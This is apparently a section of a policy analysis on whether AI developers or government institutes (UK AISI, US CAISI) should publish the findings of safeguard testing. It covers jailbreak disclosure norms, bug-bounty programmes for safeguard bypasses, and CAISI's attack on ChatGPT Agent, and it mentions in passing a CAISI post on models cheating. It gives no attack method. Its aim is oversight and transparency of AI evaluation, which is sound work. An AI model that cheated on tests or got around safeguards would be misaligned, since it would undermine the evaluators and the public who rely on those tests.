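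The institutes could clear up most of this with a short note like METR's, which reveals nothing confidential. They could borrow from AEF-1, a standard that covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

### Should developers write the account?

Supporters of developer-written accounts can point to software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the problem before publishing. In early September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre proposed adapting this practice to AI in a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they welcomed new programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic reward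 outsiders for finding ways around their safeguards. They advised developers to define what counts as success, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to reproduce. Professional Security reports that the advice drew on UK AISI's experience of testing safeguards.

Reporting jailbreaks privately to companies is valuable. UK AISI had weekly meetings with OpenAI, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argued that independent researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks.

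But all this is a reason to delay publication, not to have the company write the account. In software security, the person who found the flaw is normally free to describe it once the company has had time to fix it. OpenAI fixed CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent within one business day, so CAISI could have safely published its own description by September. The joint post is about reports from outsiders, and it left open how public such programmes should be, so it isn't a policy on who should publish the institute's findings.

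According to the post, some attacks work on several companies' models, which does favour secrecy. If OpenAI blocks a jailbreak that still works on Claude, publishing it could do harm. An institute that tests both companies' models is better placed than either company to notice this. Whoever writes the account can give an attack's success rate without explaining how to carry it out, as US AISI did in January 2025.

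Trust is a better argument for keeping some findings private. Testers find more when they can see how the safeguards work, and a company will share its list of known vulnerabilities more readily if it doesn't expect to read about them in a government report. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic concluded from its work with the institutes that deeper access for government testers could lead to more sophisticated discoveries. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that outside testers will need more access as models become more sophisticated. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that close collaboration with industry makes it possible to share information to reduce risks, according to Parallel Parliament.

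Critics see the same dependence as a threat to honesty, because an institute that needs a company's goodwill may hold back. UK AISI's record in 2026 is fairly reassuring. Its August incident report was embarrassing for both OpenAI and Anthropic, yet OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra before the launch in early September. By the end of that month, UK AISI knew that Anthropic had withheld a model, and it still published a harsh post about Astra. Self-censorship is hard to rule out, though, because an institute might soften a sentence without anyone asking it to, which would leave no clause or email as evidence.

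A company's admission of a flaw also carries some weight because the company has an interest in hiding it, and only the developer can properly explain what it changed in response. This argument applies well to the GPT-5.5 card, in which OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had been unable to verify its final safeguards. It is weaker for the September 2025 posts, because admitting a flaw does a company little harm once the flaw is fixed. A company has most reason to leave out findings about flaws it can't fix, because publishing those would do it the most harm.

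The risk of public contradiction by the institute would discourage a developer from leaving out something important, if the institute is free to contradict it. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is without seeing the agreements. The institutes' notices are a weak check on what the developers chose to publish, because the institutes recommended the developers' posts in them but added no findings.

Companies choose favourable wording, and government authors aren't neutral either. CAISI's announcement on DeepSeek included a cabinet secretary's praise for American AI, and UK AISI described its own badly supervised test as a controlled evaluation. Readers should therefore have two accounts to compare, as they did in October 2026. The arguments about fixes, security and trust justify delaying publication and letting the developer check for secrets, but not leaving the public with only the developer's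 version.

### Why the companies wrote the main account in 2025

The shift between the joint reports of 2024 and the posts of 2025 has at least three possible explanations.

In return for giving the institutes unusually deep access, the companies may have insisted on publishing first or on being the only ones to publish. OpenAI required approval of METR's GPT-5 report that same summer, so it was willing to ask for control over what outsiders wrote. But UK AISI published its own findings on three named Claude models eleven weeks after the September posts, and two days later CAISI published its post on cheating, which named several OpenAI models. If the companies had a general right to stop publication, they were not using it to keep embarrassing findings about their models out of government posts.

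New instructions to the institutes could also have caused the shift. This explanation fits the American institute very well. Lutnick's list of tasks did not include publishing, the AI Action Plan called for CAISI to collaborate with American developers, and no report devoted to an American model has followed.

It fits the British institute poorly. The February 2025 name change narrowed the subjects UK AISI would cover, and critics objected to this at the time. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted by Meyer (2025) in Fortune, worried that the government would leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed, including bias. His quoted objection was not about secrecy. UK AISI then published a great deal about American models in 2026 under the same narrower mandate.

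Finally, the testing had changed. In 2024 the institutes mostly measured one fixed version of a model over a short period, and such results fit naturally in a table of scores. In 2025 UK AISI was attacking prototypes that OpenAI kept altering in response, work that naturally produces bug reports for engineers. A success rate measured in June might apply to a system that no longer existed in July, and the findings were hard to separate from confidential details of the safeguards.

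Later publications in Britain mostly support the explanation that jailbreak findings are harder to report independently. UK AISI has written its own posts about hacking and sabotage, while its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 became public in OpenAI's system card. But independent reports are clearly possible, since the 2024 report on Sonnet gave success rates for jailbreaks and UK AISI published a paper on safeguard weaknesses in February 2026.

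The change in testing probably explains most of what happened in Britain, and the new mandate probably explains most of what happened in the United States. Developer control could have played a part in both countries. When testers have deep access to a model, their findings contain more of the company's secrets, so the company has more reason to want a say in the text.

| Evidence | Developer control | New mandates | Change in testing |
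|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements before and after the shift | A new right for the company to approve reports or publish first | New duties to support industry, with no company veto | Similar publication terms, with more confidential material covered |
| Drafts and emails from summer 2025 | The company asks the institute to drop or change its report | Officials tell staff to leave publication to the companies | Staff never plan a report, because the safeguards keep changing |
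| A later safeguard test on one fixed version | The company still writes the main account | CAISI stays silent and UK AISI publishes | Both institutes publish scores |

The drafts may be the most promising of these. If UK AISI followed its own procedure in May 2025, it would have outlined a report on OpenAI's safeguards before the attacks began. A shelved outline and a note of who shelved it would be far better evidence than anything now public. Someone could request them under Britain's freedom-of-information law, which covers government departments, but the exemptions for commercial interests and national security might well block the request.
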